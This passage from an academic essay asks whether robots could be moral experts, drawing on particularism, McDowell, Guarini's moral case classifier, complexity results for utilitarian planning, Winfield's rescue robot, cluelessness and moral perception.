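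The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism but are still generalists. They think the conditions can be fully stated in a set of rules small enough for a person to manage. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, tests this on promises. The fact that an act would keep a promise counts in its favour, unless somebody forced you to make the promise. But you should keep a forced promise not to harm innocent people, so that exception needs its own exception. The rules would also have to cover promises to kill a friend's enemy or strangle his neighbour's cat, promises from which the other person has released you, and foolish promises to yourself.

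We could shorten the list by saying that a promise counts unless its content is immoral, but that doesn't cover every case, and a robot would need moral judgment to apply it. Tsu points out that particularists are happy to accept another version, that a promise counts unless there is a good explanation of why it doesn't, because it hardly rules anything out.

Tsu's examples show that the list of exceptions is long, but not that it is infinite. He allows that the rules about promises might be finite in number, and objects mainly that people's limited minds couldn't manage all the rules they would need. A nurse couldn't use a list of two million exceptions, but a computer could easily store one. If generalists are right that the list is finite, and it is only too long for people, a machine could have an advantage over any human judge. But the machine would first need the list, which no human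 could write out.

### McDowell on what a kind person knows

The philosopher John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) gives the classic argument that no such list exists. McDowell starts with a kind person, who can reliably tell what kindness requires of her. He regards this sensitivity as a sort of knowledge, but denies that it consists of principles that would let anyone who knew the facts work out her verdicts. He argues that however carefully she wrote down her view of how to live, sooner or later applying the code mechanically would strike her as wrong in some case. He thinks this would happen because no code could capture her view (the uncodifiability claim), not because she had changed her mind.

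One objection is that without a rule, nothing would make a person's moral verdicts consistent. If she calls two acts kind, she must be applying the same concept to both, and it is hard to see what makes it the same concept if no formula does. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit what he is doing now as well as they fit what the teacher meant. Giving him a formula might not help, because he could misapply that too. McDowell concludes that people agree about how to go on because they share a "form of life", which includes their interests, their reactions and their sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on this, then depending on it is not a defect peculiar to ethics.

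In hard cases, a kind person may therefore be unable to prove her verdict to someone who disagrees. She can describe the case again, compare it with others, and hope that he comes to see it as she does.

The weakest part of McDowell's argument is the claim that every moral code will eventually fail. He supports it by appealing to our experience of moral life. Most of us have had a rule fail us, but that shows only that the codes we have written so far are incomplete. His example of adding 2 answers an objection to uncodifiability, but it can't establish that ethics is uncodifiable, since there is a formula for adding 2.

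The example also makes it harder to use McDowell against robots. A pocket calculator has no form of life, yet it goes from 1000 to 1002 every time. So a machine can give the answers we count as correct in our shared practice without taking part in that practice. But the calculator's designers had a formula to work from, and if McDowell is right, nobody has a formula for kindness.

### The argument against robots

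Put together with a common picture of computers, uncodifiability gives a short argument:

1. An expert's moral judgment does not follow any finite set of rules.
2. A robot can only follow a finite set of rules.
3. So no robot can be a moral expert.

The two premises are about different kinds of rule. Guarini, writing about neural networks, distinguishes the rules that run a program from what he calls substantive moral rules. A network has an equation that determines how strongly each unit responds to the signals it receives, and a procedure that adjusts the connections during training. Neither includes terms for promises, harm or consent, and the same equation could be used in a network that sorts photographs of cats.

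If "rules" means moral rules, the first premise is what particularists believe, but the second is false. Many programmers have built robots that consult a list of moral rules, but they can also build robots without one. If "rules" means any rules, the second premise is true of ordinary computers. But then the first premise means that no finite procedure could produce an expert's verdicts, and particularism gives us no reason to believe that. Dancy's holism is about what makes acts right or wrong, and implies nothing about how a person or robot can tell which they are. Groff and Symons defend a stronger claim of this sort, but their defense depends on a controversial view of causation.

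A particularist can argue that if particularism is true, every robot will be wrong in at least one possible case. A trained network, with all its connection strengths written out, is a finite formula that takes a description of a case and returns a verdict. If a robot using that formula were right in every possible case, the formula would be a complete code of ethics, and particularism would be false.

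If no formula of any length could capture morality, a robot running a finite program seems bound to go wrong somewhere. But this is only a small obstacle to robots becoming moral experts, since an expert need only be right markedly more often than most people. The same reasoning also applies to us. If a sufficiently detailed description of a nurse's brain would let someone predict her verdicts, that description is a finite formula that goes wrong somewhere too, but nobody would call it a moral principle. Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short enough to use as a premise when deciding what to do. A billion connection strengths are not surveyable, and no one could use them to explain to the old man why his daughter ought to be told. Particularists can therefore say that there are no surveyable principles without denying that finite brains, or finite machines, often judge well.

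### Learning right from wrong

It remains to be shown how a machine could learn to judge well without being given moral rules. In a well-known argument published in 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith claim that even people couldn't do this if particularism were true. A child learns the words "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples. She then applies them to new cases, and other people mostly understand her and often agree. The three philosophers argue that she could not do this unless right acts had something in common that she had picked up from the examples. What right acts share must also be describable in non-moral terms, because two acts can't differ in rightness without differing in some other way. They conclude that a pattern connects the ordinary features of acts with their moral status, and that particularism is therefore false.

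If they are right, the prospects for a robot are good. A pattern that children can learn from a few thousand examples is the sort that engineers train networks to find, although the argument doesn't guarantee that a machine could find it from the examples we have.

Dancy, a particularist, suggested that neural networks might show how to learn right from wrong without principles. Paul Churchland has developed this idea in the most detail. In *Rules*, he points out that it is extremely difficult to write down rules that would turn somebody into a skilled pianist, basketball player or chess master, and that no living creature could search through all its rules for the relevant ones in time to act. As Tsu describes Churchland's alternative, a brain or a network learns prototypes, which are clusters of features that typical members of a category have. A typical lie, for example, is false, deliberate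 and meant to harm somebody by misleading him. A white lie about a haircut has only some of these features, and we still recognise it as a lie, though not a typical one.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that this is still a pattern. If an act counts as wrong when it has enough of the central features, we can list the combinations that are enough, joined by "or". Tsu objects that members of the category needn't share all the features in a prototype, and that a list joined by "or" can't explain why one lie is more typical than another, since both satisfy the list. The second objection is right about a bare list, but it is easily answered by adding scores. If each feature has a score and an act belongs to the category when its total reaches a threshold, an act that scores well above the threshold is more typical than one that barely reaches it. So prototypes don't by themselves refute the claim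 that there is a pattern, though they suggest that it may be unlike anything we would normally call a principle.

McDowell offers particularists a bolder answer. In a passage Tsu quotes, he suggests that however many things we list that a moral word applies to, we may be unable to group just those things together in non-moral terms. Philosophers call this shapelessness. Kind acts have their kindness in common, but only someone who shares our form of life can see it. The child learns because she already laughs, fears and takes offence at roughly the same things as her teachers.

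This is the particularist answer that should worry engineers. If moral categories had no shape that an outsider could detect, a robot might fit every training example and then go wrong on the first new kind of case, like Wittgenstein's pupil after 1000. The Dreyfuses had the same worry about networks that don't share our sense of which cases are alike. But the worry is partly empirical, because an outsider who learns to predict our verdicts in new cases must have found some shape in them, whatever McDowell says about what an outsider can understand.

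Machines have had some success at this. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a network called Delphi that gave a favorable verdict on helping a friend but not on helping a friend spread fake news, which is the sort of reversal holists describe. But in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) found that changing as few as three to five words in a way that reversed the right verdict could cut the accuracy of some moral classifiers from 99.8% to 51%.

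Learning from examples can also go wrong because a true generalisation need not describe what usually happens. The philosophers Mark Lance and Margaret Little, whom Jun Kyung You discusses, give the example "fish eggs develop into fish". Most fish eggs never do, but the statement correctly describes what happens to them in the conditions that reveal what they are. Lance and Little think that "lying is wrong" is similar. Lying is fine in the board game Diplomacy, where players are meant to deceive each other, but only because they have agreed to it. They needed to agree because lying is normally wrong. A machine that learned from transcripts of Diplomacy could conclude that lying is normal and honesty the exception. It would have to learn which cases are the basic ones, and it can't do that by counting how often each kind occurs.

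### Guarini's network

Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion with a small network, the Moral Case Classifier, and described his most detailed analysis of it in 2013. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. There are six possible motives, such as revenge and self-defence, and eight possible consequences, such as many innocent people being saved. Guarini represented each phrase as a pattern of numbers and fed the phrases one at a time into the network's eight input units. The signals passed through 24 hidden units to a single output unit. Another 24 units stored a copy of the previous step, so that the network could combine "Jill", "kills" and "Jack" into one case.

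Guarini trained the network on 59 cases, with a target output of 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible, and tested it on 267 more. He never gave it a moral rule. Some networks learned nothing when given a target verdict only at the end of a case, but did much better when he trained them to classify each case as it unfolded. He could not get reliable results with fewer than 24 hidden units.

One group of cases came from a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to treat letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone for the same purpose as impermissible. It was trained on only four cases of each kind, and it then classified all 33 test cases of each kind in the same way as those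 four. The network therefore generalised, although a particularist might have hoped for some variation in its verdicts on the 33 killings.

Guarini wanted to know whether the network processed killing and freedom from the burden as separate considerations or processed each combination as an indivisible whole. He first tested it on incomplete cases. When the input was only that Jack kills Jill, the network classified the case as impermissible. When he replaced the action with a meaningless pattern but kept the freedom from the burden, the network classified the case as permissible. Each feature alone seemed to push the output toward one verdict.

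Guarini then looked at the 24 hidden units, whose activity can be treated as a point in a 24-dimensional space where similar cases lie close together. Along the main dimension, killing, revenge and the suffering of innocent people moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and relief from extreme suffering moved it the other way. One case that he examined closely, of killing to escape a burden, lay nearer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, by a measure of distance that allows for how spread out each group is, but its final output was still impermissible. His explanation is that freedom outweighed killing in the hidden units and killing outweighed freedom at the output, although each factor counted in the same direction at both stages.

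Guarini concluded that the network is best described by *contributory standards*, which fix whether a feature counts for or against an act but let its strength vary with the case. These standards resemble Ross's duties. He had already questioned in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* whether networks support Dancy's view. He now added that if killing had no tendency to count for or against an act outside a particular case, a learner could carry nothing over from old cases to new ones and would have to store every verdict separately. This is a strong argument against extreme holism but a weaker one against Dancy, who allows features to have a default direction that the context can reverse.

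The experiment is better evidence about networks than about morality. Guarini chose the features and the verdicts, and if he did so by weighing considerations against each other, a network trained on his choices would naturally end up weighing them too. He also grants that a more complex system might turn out differently. But the classifier is a counterexample to the claim that a machine can judge moral cases only by applying moral rules it was given. It also shows that something like a principle can emerge in a system that was never taught one.

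The network's biggest limitation is that it receives the relevant features ready-made. Guarini observes that slavery and rape both violate a person's autonomy, but a network with no input for autonomy could not use this similarity. A person who learns the concept may suddenly see many old cases differently, whereas the network would need new training.

### Do rules tell us what to notice?

Perhaps moral rules are needed at an earlier stage, to pick out the features that matter. Before we can test a maxim, we have to describe the act, and the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman argues that we do this with what she calls rules of moral salience, which mark out things like lying, stealing and helping as worth attention. If these rules were complete, they would solve a Kantian robot's problem of how to state its maxim.

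Tsu argues that robots couldn't be moral experts if particularism is correct. Almost anything can matter morally in the right circumstances. The colour of your shoelaces matters if you promised your girlfriend that you would wear the yellow ones. The day of the week matters if Tuesday is the funeral of a friend who died saving your life. Rules can also mislead us. Most people would list causing pain as morally relevant, but the jab when a nurse takes blood for a cholesterol test has no moral significance.

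Herman could say that the rule about promises already covers the shoelaces. Tsu replies that a tired man may be fully committed to keeping his promises and still not notice his shoelaces. He is right, but this shows only that having the rule is not enough. To show that we can do without the rule, Tsu relies on McDowell's idea that competent people simply see what matters, much as we get a joke without working out from a rule about humour that it is funny. When Tsu promises to meet his wife for dinner, he doesn't check whether anyone forced him to.

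How moral judgment feels is weak evidence here. We don't notice ourselves applying rules of grammar either, but linguists have good reasons to think that we rely on some. Tsu admits that the checking might be unconscious, but offers a better argument against it. If we had to check every feature that could matter, consciously or not, we would never finish. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to move a wagon with a time bomb on it and is still checking which facts are relevant when the bomb goes off. This is the frame problem, which Tsu considers a problem for AI but not for human beings, who usually see at once what matters.

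Tsu can't easily keep this contrast, because he also uses neural networks to explain how people manage without rules. A trained network responds to the whole input at once, as he thinks we do, rather than going through a list of possible features and rejecting them one by one. If that is how people avoid the frame problem, a robot with a suitable network might avoid it in the same way, and Dennett's example would apply only to robots programmed to work through lists.

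The robot would still have to learn the right responses. Suppose the old man refuses his tablets on the day of a friend's funeral because they make him light-headed and he has to give a speech. An experienced carer would see straight away that the funeral mattered, though no rule about medicine mentions funerals. A robot could recognise this too, but only if it knew that the funeral was today and had learned enough about people to understand why speaking at a friend's funeral could be a reason to miss a tablet.

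## How hard the utilitarian calculation is

If particularism is correct, a robot has to notice what matters in each new case without a rule to guide it. If utilitarianism is correct, only well-being matters, but the robot still has to work out how its possible acts would affect it. The program Jeremy does the arithmetic, but the person at the keyboard supplies the list of acts, their probabilities and the ratings. A robot alone in the old man's kitchen would have to think of the possible acts itself, forecast what each would lead to, and judge how good or bad that would be for everyone affected. Some of the difficulties in doing this would defeat any judge, human or machine, so they don't count against robots in particular, while others affect only machines.

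### How quickly plans multiply

The robot makes many choices in a morning, such as whether to ask the man why he is refusing, whether to ring his daughter, and whether to ring the clinic. Each yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possible plans, so ten choices give 1,024 plans and thirty give about a billion. A computer that checked a billion plans a second could check every plan for thirty choices in about a second, but it would need 13 days for fifty choices and about 37 years for sixty.

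The order of the acts can matter too, since ringing the daughter before talking to the man is different from ringing her afterwards. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) counts the plans both ways. Excluding the plan of doing nothing, four possible acts give 15 plans if order doesn't matter and 64 if it does. By the same formulas, ten acts give 1,023 and 9,864,100 plans, respectively.

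These numbers matter only if the acts affect each other. If each act, such as ringing the clinic, added the same amount of well-being whatever else the robot did, the robot could settle thirty choices with thirty small comparisons. Stenseke compares the problem to making a salad. Somebody who loves both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may find them disgusting together, so she can't find the best salad by rating each ingredient separately. In the same way, it may be kind to ask the man why he is refusing, and reasonable to ring his daughter, but if the robot does both, he may conclude that it asked only to report him.

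### What the complexity results prove

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*², and intractable if the number grows faster, as 2ⁿ does. Most of the results that Stenseke applies to ethics are established theorems.

He begins by assuming, generously, that the machine has an "oracle", an imaginary device that gives the value of any act or plan in a single step, so the machine doesn't need to forecast. It can then find the best of *n* single acts with *n* questions, and the best plan of at most two acts with about *n*². But finding the best plan of any length takes about 2ⁿ questions, or about *n*! (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1) if the order of the acts matters. Even a robot with perfect foresight could therefore run out of time to find the best plan.

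The salad problem is *NP-hard*. Roughly, this means a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, such as fitting a school's lessons into a timetable. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

Without the oracle, the robot also has to work out how likely each outcome is. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events affect which. Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley, with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is raining and whether the operators are stressed. If the events form a chain, with each affecting only the next, the calculation is quick, taking about 120 steps for thirty yes-or-no events. If the arrows can form any pattern, finding an exact probability is NP-hard, and so is finding an approximate one with guaranteed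 accuracy.

There are fast approximations for special cases, such as networks in which no conditional probability is very close to zero. This restriction is awkward for a utilitarian, because the tiny chance that a missed dose will cause a stroke may be the most important number in the calculation.

Planning is even harder when the world changes while the robot is looking elsewhere. Stenseke imagines the manager of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where a babysitter who attends to one child loses track of another. In the general version of this problem, even approximating the best policy is intractable. If a robot must plan indefinitely in a world it only partly observes, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case, however long it runs.

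It is less clear whether utilitarianism is harder to compute than its rivals. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) defined what a machine would have to do to satisfy each of several ethical positions and analysed how long this would take. He found that consequentialism and duty-based ethics were equally complex, and that both were harder than hedonism, which he treated as a separate position. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Reynolds found that consequentialism and duty-based ethics both take exponential time in the worst case.

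Another group reached a conflicting result. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended ethical principles from single acts to whole plans. Stenseke and Balkenius report that in a later analysis by the same three researchers, the time needed to check a plan against duty-based principles grew only in proportion to the plan's size. Checking it against utilitarianism was PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than any problem in NP. The difference makes sense if checking for duties means looking for forbidden acts in the plan, because a utilitarian has to compare the plan with every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. But a Kantian who has to work out what would happen if everyone acted on her maxim also has to forecast consequences. So whether duties are easier to check than utility depends on which duty-based theory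 one programs.

### Why a rough answer may be good enough

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He is right if the usual assumptions of computer science hold, but a moral expert doesn't have to be perfect. Stenseke himself accepts that AI may do better than people at many tasks involved in ethical decisions.

The proofs show that no fast method solves every possible problem, but they concern the worst case and leave open how hard it is to plan a typical morning with the old man. If the brain is a physical system that computes no faster than other computers in the relevant sense, a nurse can't solve intractable problems either. She considers three or four plans and picks a decent one. A robot that considered ten thousand sensible plans would still miss nearly all of the billion possible plans, but it might well find a better one than she did. Go programs can beat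 the best human players without examining every possible game.

Stenseke and Balkenius tested how much a machine gives up by taking shortcuts. They simulated ten recurring situations, in which different acts were worth between −40 and +40. One program tried every act and then searched its records for the best one whenever a situation came back. Another repeated any act that had turned out well enough, which was much faster but left it with satisfactory acts rather than the best ones. A third also tried every act, but then stored the best one as a rule for that situation. It did as well as the first with a twentieth of the computation.

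This supports the idea, familiar from Hare, that a utilitarian should usually follow rules. But the stored rules worked because the same ten situations kept coming back with the same values, and because the programs could try every act to find out how good it was. The old man's robot can't learn this way, because it would have to humiliate him to find out how bad that is.

### A robot that looks ten seconds ahead

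Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, avoided this kind of trial and error by testing a robot's possible actions in simulation first. They used small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Every half second, a laptop simulated about thirty possible next actions, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated the danger of each to the robot and to others. They illustrate the method with a simplified case in which a human is walking towards the hole and the robot has four options. They rate danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

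| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot looks after itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it goes right and risks a low-speed collision that would stop her from reaching the hole. Adding up the two columns would give the same answer, since going right has the lowest total, 8. But the rule isn't utilitarian, because any difference in the human's safety takes priority over the robot's safety.

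In the experiments, a second robot stood in for the human. It couldn't detect the hole and drove straight towards it, and the first robot intercepted it every time. The researchers then added a third robot, so that two were heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, describes one of the failures as showing "really great dithering", with the robot switching between the two until it was too late to save either. When the rescuer succeeded, it was largely because small differences in where and when the robots started had broken the tie.

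On the utilitarian formula, saving either robot was as good as saving the other, and better than saving neither. The rescuer failed because it had no way to break the tie and stick to its choice, which had little to do with forecasting or moral theory. A person might freeze too, but most people would pick someone. The researchers deliberately didn't add a rule for choosing because they thought the choice of rule was an ethical matter. But if the two robots really are equally worth saving, the rescuer could choose by coin toss.

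Robots can therefore forecast well enough to help, at least over ten seconds. This one assumed that the others would keep moving in a straight line, which wasn't quite true, but it corrected the error by making a new forecast every half second. That works when mistakes show up quickly, but if the old man's daughter slowly loses trust in the robot over several months, the robot may find out too late to correct anything.

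The robot was also given much of the information it needed. A tracking system supplied everyone's location, and the researchers had specified that holes are bad. Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, a philosopher quoted in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), fairly concludes that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, which is a weaker claim than saying it can choose the right act all things considered.

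### Effects that nobody can foresee

An act's consequences can continue for centuries, and in 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are clueless about nearly all of them. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a compassionate whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even small acts can change who meets whom and when, and therefore which children are conceived. Those children's acts then affect other lives, so the effects we can foresee may be a tiny part of the total.

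How serious this problem is depends on the version of utilitarianism. It is most serious if only actual consequences count, as in what Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, calls a standard statement of objective consequentialism. Suppose that the unforeseeable effects of a choice follow a bell curve, are equally likely to favour either act, and are typically a thousand times as large as the foreseeable ones. The act that looks better will then really be better about 50.04% of the time. Even somebody who judged the foreseeable effects perfectly would hardly be right more often than somebody who tossed a coin, so no human or robot would be an expert judge in Driver's sense.

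The expected-value version fares better. In a 2016 reply to Lenman, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. In simple cases, we have no reason to think that the unforeseeable effects favour one act over the other. Waiting an hour with the tablets is as likely to lead to a dictator as not waiting. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, so the robot can decide by the effects it can foresee.

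Complex cases are different because we do have reasons, but they conflict and we can't tell how to weigh them. A programme that saves children from malaria will affect how many people live in a country, what they earn and perhaps how they vote, and some of these effects might be good and others bad. Greaves thinks the cancelling argument fails here, and this seems right. We can't treat the unknown effects as a coin toss when we have evidence about them that we don't know how to combine.

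Cluelessness is therefore a much larger problem for the minister dividing a vaccine budget among forty towns than for the robot in the kitchen. Unfortunately, decisions like the minister's are also where a computer's arithmetic gives it the greatest advantage over people.

A machine might reduce complex cluelessness by knowing more history and economics than any minister, but it can't eliminate the problem. Stenseke mentions the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance to the weather could produce a tornado a few weeks later. If errors in a forecast double every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements 1,024 times as accurate, which would be beyond any judge, human or machine.

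### Would a better forecaster be a better moral judge?

If utilitarianism is correct, someone who values outcomes correctly should usually make better moral judgments if she forecasts better, though better forecasts don't always improve her decisions.

*Actual Utility and the Move to Expected Utility* discusses a doctor, Jill, who can give her patient a second-best treatment that will certainly cure him, or gamble on one that might be the best but might also kill him. Suppose the safe treatment is worth 8, and there are two risky treatments, one worth 10 and the other worth −100, but Jill can't tell which is which. Each risky treatment has an expected value of −45, so she should choose the safe one.

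Now suppose she consults a machine that identifies the better risky treatment 90% of the time. Following its advice has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so she should still choose the safe treatment. The gamble becomes worthwhile only if the machine is right more than about 98.2% of the time. Below that threshold, better forecasts don't change what she should do. If the machine is right 90% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 99%, it will calculate that the gamble is worth 8.9 and recommend it, and one patient in ten will die. A less accurate machine that estimated its accuracy correctly would be a better moral judge, because it would recommend the safe treatment.

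Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that are resolved within months or a few years, such as whether a government will fall. Even if a machine beat every human forecaster on such questions, this would be weak evidence that it could foresee effects a century away, because nobody has been able to check forecasts that far ahead. It also wouldn't show that the machine could predict how the old man would feel if it rang his daughter, which it needs to predict this morning.

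### One person's well-being against another's

Even a robot that could forecast events perfectly would still have to work out how much well-being they contain. To do this, it would need to know what well-being is and how to add up the well-being of different people. *Utilitarianism* (Bykvist 2009) covers these two questions in separate chapters.

Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory of well-being. Hedonists think it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it consists of getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Suppose the robot could hide the old man's tablets in his porridge, certain that nobody would ever find out. If hedonism is correct, the trick doesn't harm him, and he stays healthy. If a desire theory is correct, it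 may harm him, because he wants not to be deceived. If an objective-list theory is correct and the list includes control over one's own life, it also harms him. Utilitarians who agree about everything that would happen could therefore still disagree about what the robot should do.

More data won't settle what is good for a person, and the question is no easier for people than for machines. But a mistake might do more harm in a machine, because a manufacturer could install the same wrong theory in a million household robots, whereas human carers hold different, half-formed views.

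Comparing people's happiness is also difficult. *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* treats both the measurement of happiness and its comparison between people as crucial questions. Economists can measure how strongly one person prefers things by offering her gambles. To use invented figures, suppose the old man most wants the robot to leave him in peace, which we score as 1, and least wants it to ring his daughter, which we score as 0. If he is indifferent between a second offer of the tablets and a gamble with a 70% chance of peace and a 30% chance of the phone call, the second offer is worth 0.7 to him. We can do the same for his daughter, who wants the opposite, but their choices don't show how his scale compares with hers. Multiplying all of one person's numbers by three doesn't change any of that person's choices, but it can change the total.

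| | Leave him in peace | Offer the tablets again | Ring his daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old man | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Daughter | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | **1.2** | 1 |
| Total if her feelings are three times as strong | 1 | 2.2 | **3** |
| Total if his feelings are three times as strong | **3** | 2.6 | 1 |

Any of the three acts could be best, depending on a number that we can't infer from either person's choices. A programmer could stipulate that everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1, but then one person's mild preference about curtains might count as much as another person's agony. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as equal for everyone. This would give more weight to people who make finer distinctions between levels of pleasure, which seems arbitrary.

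In practice, people compare well-being all the time. A mother with one painkiller and two injured children gives it to the one who is hurting more. The economist John Harsanyi thought that we do this by imagining ourselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes, and by assuming that people's minds work in broadly similar ways. This method is fallible, but it seems to work at least some of the time. A robot may be worse at it, because it has no pain of its own to draw on and no reason to assume that its inner workings resemble ours.

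A robot could still learn to compare different people's suffering from humans who already do so. If thousands of nurses recorded which of two patients was suffering more, a robot might learn to match their judgments, perhaps with fewer careless mistakes. But if the nurses took less notice of pain in old men who don't complain, the robot would give those men too little weight in a calculation meant to treat everyone equally.

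### Noticing that someone is humiliated

The earlier calculation about ringing the daughter counted the old man's humiliation as −1. Someone had to know that he would feel humiliated before assigning that number. Another father might be pleased by such an ordinary call. To predict that this man would feel humiliated, the robot might have to notice how he changes the subject when his daughter's name comes up, and connect this with the day she took away his car keys.

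This looks very much like what Aristotelians and particularists say an expert needs. If so, a utilitarian robot would need perception as well as arithmetic. A robot that couldn't recognise humiliation would often go wrong in the same situations, whether it was designed to be utilitarian or virtuous.

The theories still require different things of a robot. A utilitarian robot has to recognize that the man is humiliated, which is a fact about his mind. It doesn't have to judge whether his humiliation counts against the act in this case, because utilitarianism already implies that it does. If particularism is correct, the robot has to get both right.

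A robot can also test its predictions about people's minds against how they react, which it mostly can't do with moral verdicts. If it predicts that the man won't mind the call, and he then refuses to speak to it for two days, it has evidence that it was wrong, and nobody has had to settle a moral question. With enough experience it might predict such reactions better than a new carer could. But proud people hide their humiliation, so a robot that learned mainly from what its patients told it would wrongly conclude that they were fine.

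## Whether moral perception needs feeling, a body or consciousness

A carer who can tell that a proud man is humiliated, although he says he is fine, has noticed something morally important that nobody pointed out. Philosophers call this moral perception. Some also use the term for something more ambitious, seeing that an act is wrong, much as one sees that a kettle is boiling. A robot might be able to notice morally important facts without being able to see that an act is wrong.

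### Noticing a need and seeing a wrong

The American philosopher Lawrence Blum described two seated subway passengers, John and Joan. A woman in her thirties is standing near them with two full shopping bags. Both see the woman and her bags, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. John may have good principles about helping people, and he might say the woman looked uncomfortable if asked. He fails before he can apply those principles, because it doesn't occur to him that there is anything to decide.

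This is moral perception in the weak sense, which depends largely on what stands out to the perceiver. A camera in the carriage would record more detail than Joan takes in, but nothing would stand out to it. The old man's robot might correctly label his expression "ashamed" whenever an engineer asked it to, but it would still be like John if it never checked his face before ringing his daughter.

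The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought people could improve their moral perception by working at it. In her example, a mother-in-law feels her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife noisy, undignified and childish, but always behaves beautifully towards her. Then she reflects that she herself is old-fashioned, snobbish and probably jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and fresh. Murdoch supposes that the couple have emigrated, so the change makes no difference to how the mother-in-law treats anybody. Murdoch thinks the mother-in-law has still done something morally important by trying to see another person justly and lovingly.

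The example shows that someone can misjudge a person without missing any facts, since the mother-in-law heard the same laugh before and after her view changed. It doesn't show that the kinder picture is the truer one, because fondness can mislead a mother-in-law as much as jealousy can.

The stronger claim is harder to defend. Tsu imagines someone in hiding who witnesses a fatal stabbing. The witness sees the dagger and hears the screams, but wrongness has no colour, size or smell, so it is puzzling how she could perceive it. David Hume thought wrongness was only a sentiment in the observer. As Tsu objects, the killing would seemingly still be wrong even if nobody felt anything about it. The philosopher Robert Audi proposes that we perceive wrongness indirectly, through the ordinary features that make an act wrong. He compares this with seeing that a man is angry. Anger isn't a shape or a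 colour either, but we see it by seeing his face.

A sceptic can answer that the witness infers that the stabbing is wrong, but too quickly to notice. This is difficult to rule out, but it matters less for robots than for the theory of knowledge. If a robot reliably moves from seeing the stabbing to judging it wrong, its verdict is equally good whether we call that step perception or inference. (Particularists and generalists disagree separately about whether the step follows a rule.) Whether the robot perceives or infers the wrongness, it must first detect the features that make the act wrong, as Joan does and John doesn't.

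### Whether a robot has to feel anything

Joan seems to notice the woman's discomfort because she cares about it. Feelings direct our attention before we start to deliberate, and they give some considerations more weight than others. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), Sharkey describes two versions of the view that morality depends on feelings. Bonnie Docherty, who opposes autonomous weapons, argues that a robot without compassion could not truly understand the value of a life it chose to take. The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks that moral judgment requires emotions such as anger and disapproval but not empathy, because empathy is biased and doesn't motivate people much.

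A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, will reply that only sensitivity to the right features matters. If Joan's concern serves to make the woman's discomfort stand out, some other mechanism could do the same in a robot. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whom Sharkey also discusses, suggests that a robot could identify violations of moral norms without any emotion. He adds that robots need empathy less than we do, because in people it counteracts selfishness. That explains why a robot might not need empathy as a restraint, but Joan isn't restraining herself when she notices the shopping bags.

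People with impaired emotions offer some evidence about whether moral perception needs feeling. They should judge poorly in all kinds of moral cases if moral judgment always depends on feeling, but only in certain cases if feeling is one of several things it relies on.

### Six patients and fifty scenarios

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six adults with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with twelve healthy people and twelve patients with brain damage elsewhere. This region, at the front of the brain, is necessary for normal social emotions. The six patients' intelligence was generally intact, and people with such damage still know the social and moral rules. But the patients' skin didn't respond normally to disturbing pictures, and interviews and reports from relatives indicated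 that five of the six had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

Everyone read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would perform some action. The "impersonal" moral scenarios involved actions like diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, while the "personal" ones involved actions like pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

| Scenarios | Number | The six patients compared with the other groups |
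|---|---|---|
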